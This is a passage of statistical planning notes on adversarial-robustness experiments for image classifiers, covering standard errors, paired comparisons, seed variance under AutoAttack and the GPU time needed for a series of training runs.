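At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 points for 10,000 images, so a 95% confidence interval extends about one point either way. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images, for which the standard error is 1.6 points. For the 300 images in the original JEM test, it is 2.9 points.

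If two networks were each tested on their own 10,000 images, the difference in their accuracy would have a standard error of 0.7 points. Testing both on the same images is more precise, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. If they disagree on a share d of n images, the standard error is about √(d/n). With 10,000 images and 10% disagreement, that is 0.3 points, so a gap of 0.6 points would be just large enough to distinguish the networks.

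A difference between two networks may come from their random seeds rather than their training methods. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, N-FGSM's AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 was 41.65% over three seeds, with a spread of 0.45 points. If that spread is a typical standard deviation, a difference would need to be about 0.7 points to be statistically significant with five seeds per setting, or about one point with three. More seeds don't remove the error from the choice of test images, because every run uses the same images.

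The signed-gradient series has eight settings: five temperatures, two smaller radii and the control with noise added once. With five seeds each, that makes 40 runs. PGD training took 117 minutes per run in the *FastAT Benchmark*. At that speed, the series would take about 78 hours on one GPU, plus the time to choose the temperature and run the attacks.
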